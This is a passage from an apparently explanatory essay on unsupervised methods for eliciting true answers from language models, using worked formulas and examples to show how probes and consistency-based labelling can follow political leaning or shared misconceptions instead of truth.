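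$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

Suppose a method scores half the solutions +2 and the other half −2. The measure is 1 if the method scores every opinion 0, 0.5 if it scores liberal opinions +2 and conservative ones −2, and 0.33 if it scores every opinion +4 because it has learned to tell politics from mathematics.

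Some methods ranked a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but none of the methods without correct labels for the task reached 0.6 on relative confidence. All of them were tested on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the mathematics, but according to Canavan and colleagues, it marked every liberal answer as correct. The labels had come to follow a rule that was easy to predict, and the procedure did not allow for statements that are neither true nor false.

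A tester could offer a third label for such questions. The researchers did this in their comparison prompts with correct answers, which labeled opinions "indeterminate", but someone first had to decide which statements were opinions.

### Partial help from combining methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains a probe on unlabeled hard questions and labeled easy ones together, in the hope that the easy questions will help it learn to detect truth. The other combines many probes, on the theory that at least some will pick up the right feature. Combined probes avoided being misled by political leaning on LIAR but not by toxicity in the online comments. Canavan and colleagues found no method that reliably handled any of the three challenges.

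Both remedies use probes, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts. The closest equivalent in a prompt would be demonstrations from an easier subject with known answers. According to a reply under Shrivastava and colleagues' post, training on easy examples works poorly when the hard ones differ too much from them, and demonstrations could have the same problem.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

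Checking whether labels agree with each other, like checking whether samples agree, catches scattered errors better than shared ones. For example, a base model trained only on text from before Copernicus might have to label twenty statements, including "The Sun moves around the Earth" and "The Earth turns on its axis". The answers accepted at the time are consistent with each other, and anyone who has seen a few can predict the rest. The modern answers are also consistent, but hardly anything in the training text resembles them.

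In an invented example, each old answer has a probability of 0.95 given the other old answers, and each modern answer has a probability of 0.60 given the other modern ones. The old set then scores higher by ln(0.95/0.60) ≈ 0.46 per statement, which adds up to about 9 over 20 statements and about 92 over 200. Adding questions therefore only makes the method favor the wrong astronomy more strongly. The consistency rule doesn't help, just as it couldn't separate the first two rows of the harmlessness example.

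Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, put this dependence on the model's training into a theorem. They treat bootstrapping and internal coherence maximization as approximate ways of finding the set of answers that a pretrained model considers most probable as a whole. If π is such a set, 𝒫(π) its probability, *N* the number of known answers and δ a small constant, their full objective is to maximize

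$$\text{accuracy on the known answers} - \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 \mathcal P(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The theory predicts success when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the correct answers. This assumption is reasonable for school mathematics, since most published solutions are right. It is weaker when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, because the people who make it also wrote the training text.

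The formula also shows why a few known answers may not be enough. Suppose there are 100 of them, δ is 0.05, and the common belief has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ against 2⁻⁶⁰ for the truth. The penalty is then 0.655 for the common belief and 0.793 for the truth. If the common belief is right on all the points with known answers, both sets of answers score 100%, and the common belief ranks higher because its penalty is smaller. The truth would rank higher only if the common belief were wrong on at least 14 of the 100, and anyone who had those 14 answers would already know there was a problem.

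These methods may be able to do more than repeat what most people think, because the training text also includes specialists' writing, and specialists' views may be easier to predict from one another than popular views are. The methods do well on TruthfulQA even allowing for the leak. But people have already published corrections of the misconceptions it tests, so the training text contained a coherent set of true answers. It would contain no such alternative to a mistake that nobody has noticed.

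This is hard to test directly. A researcher could collect beliefs that experts overturned after a model's training data ended, which would provide known answers that the training text mostly contradicts. But if the model repeated the old belief, the researcher couldn't tell whether the method had failed to elicit the correct answer or the model had never worked it out. The professor's remark avoids that ambiguity because the researchers can run the same problems without it and see which answers change.
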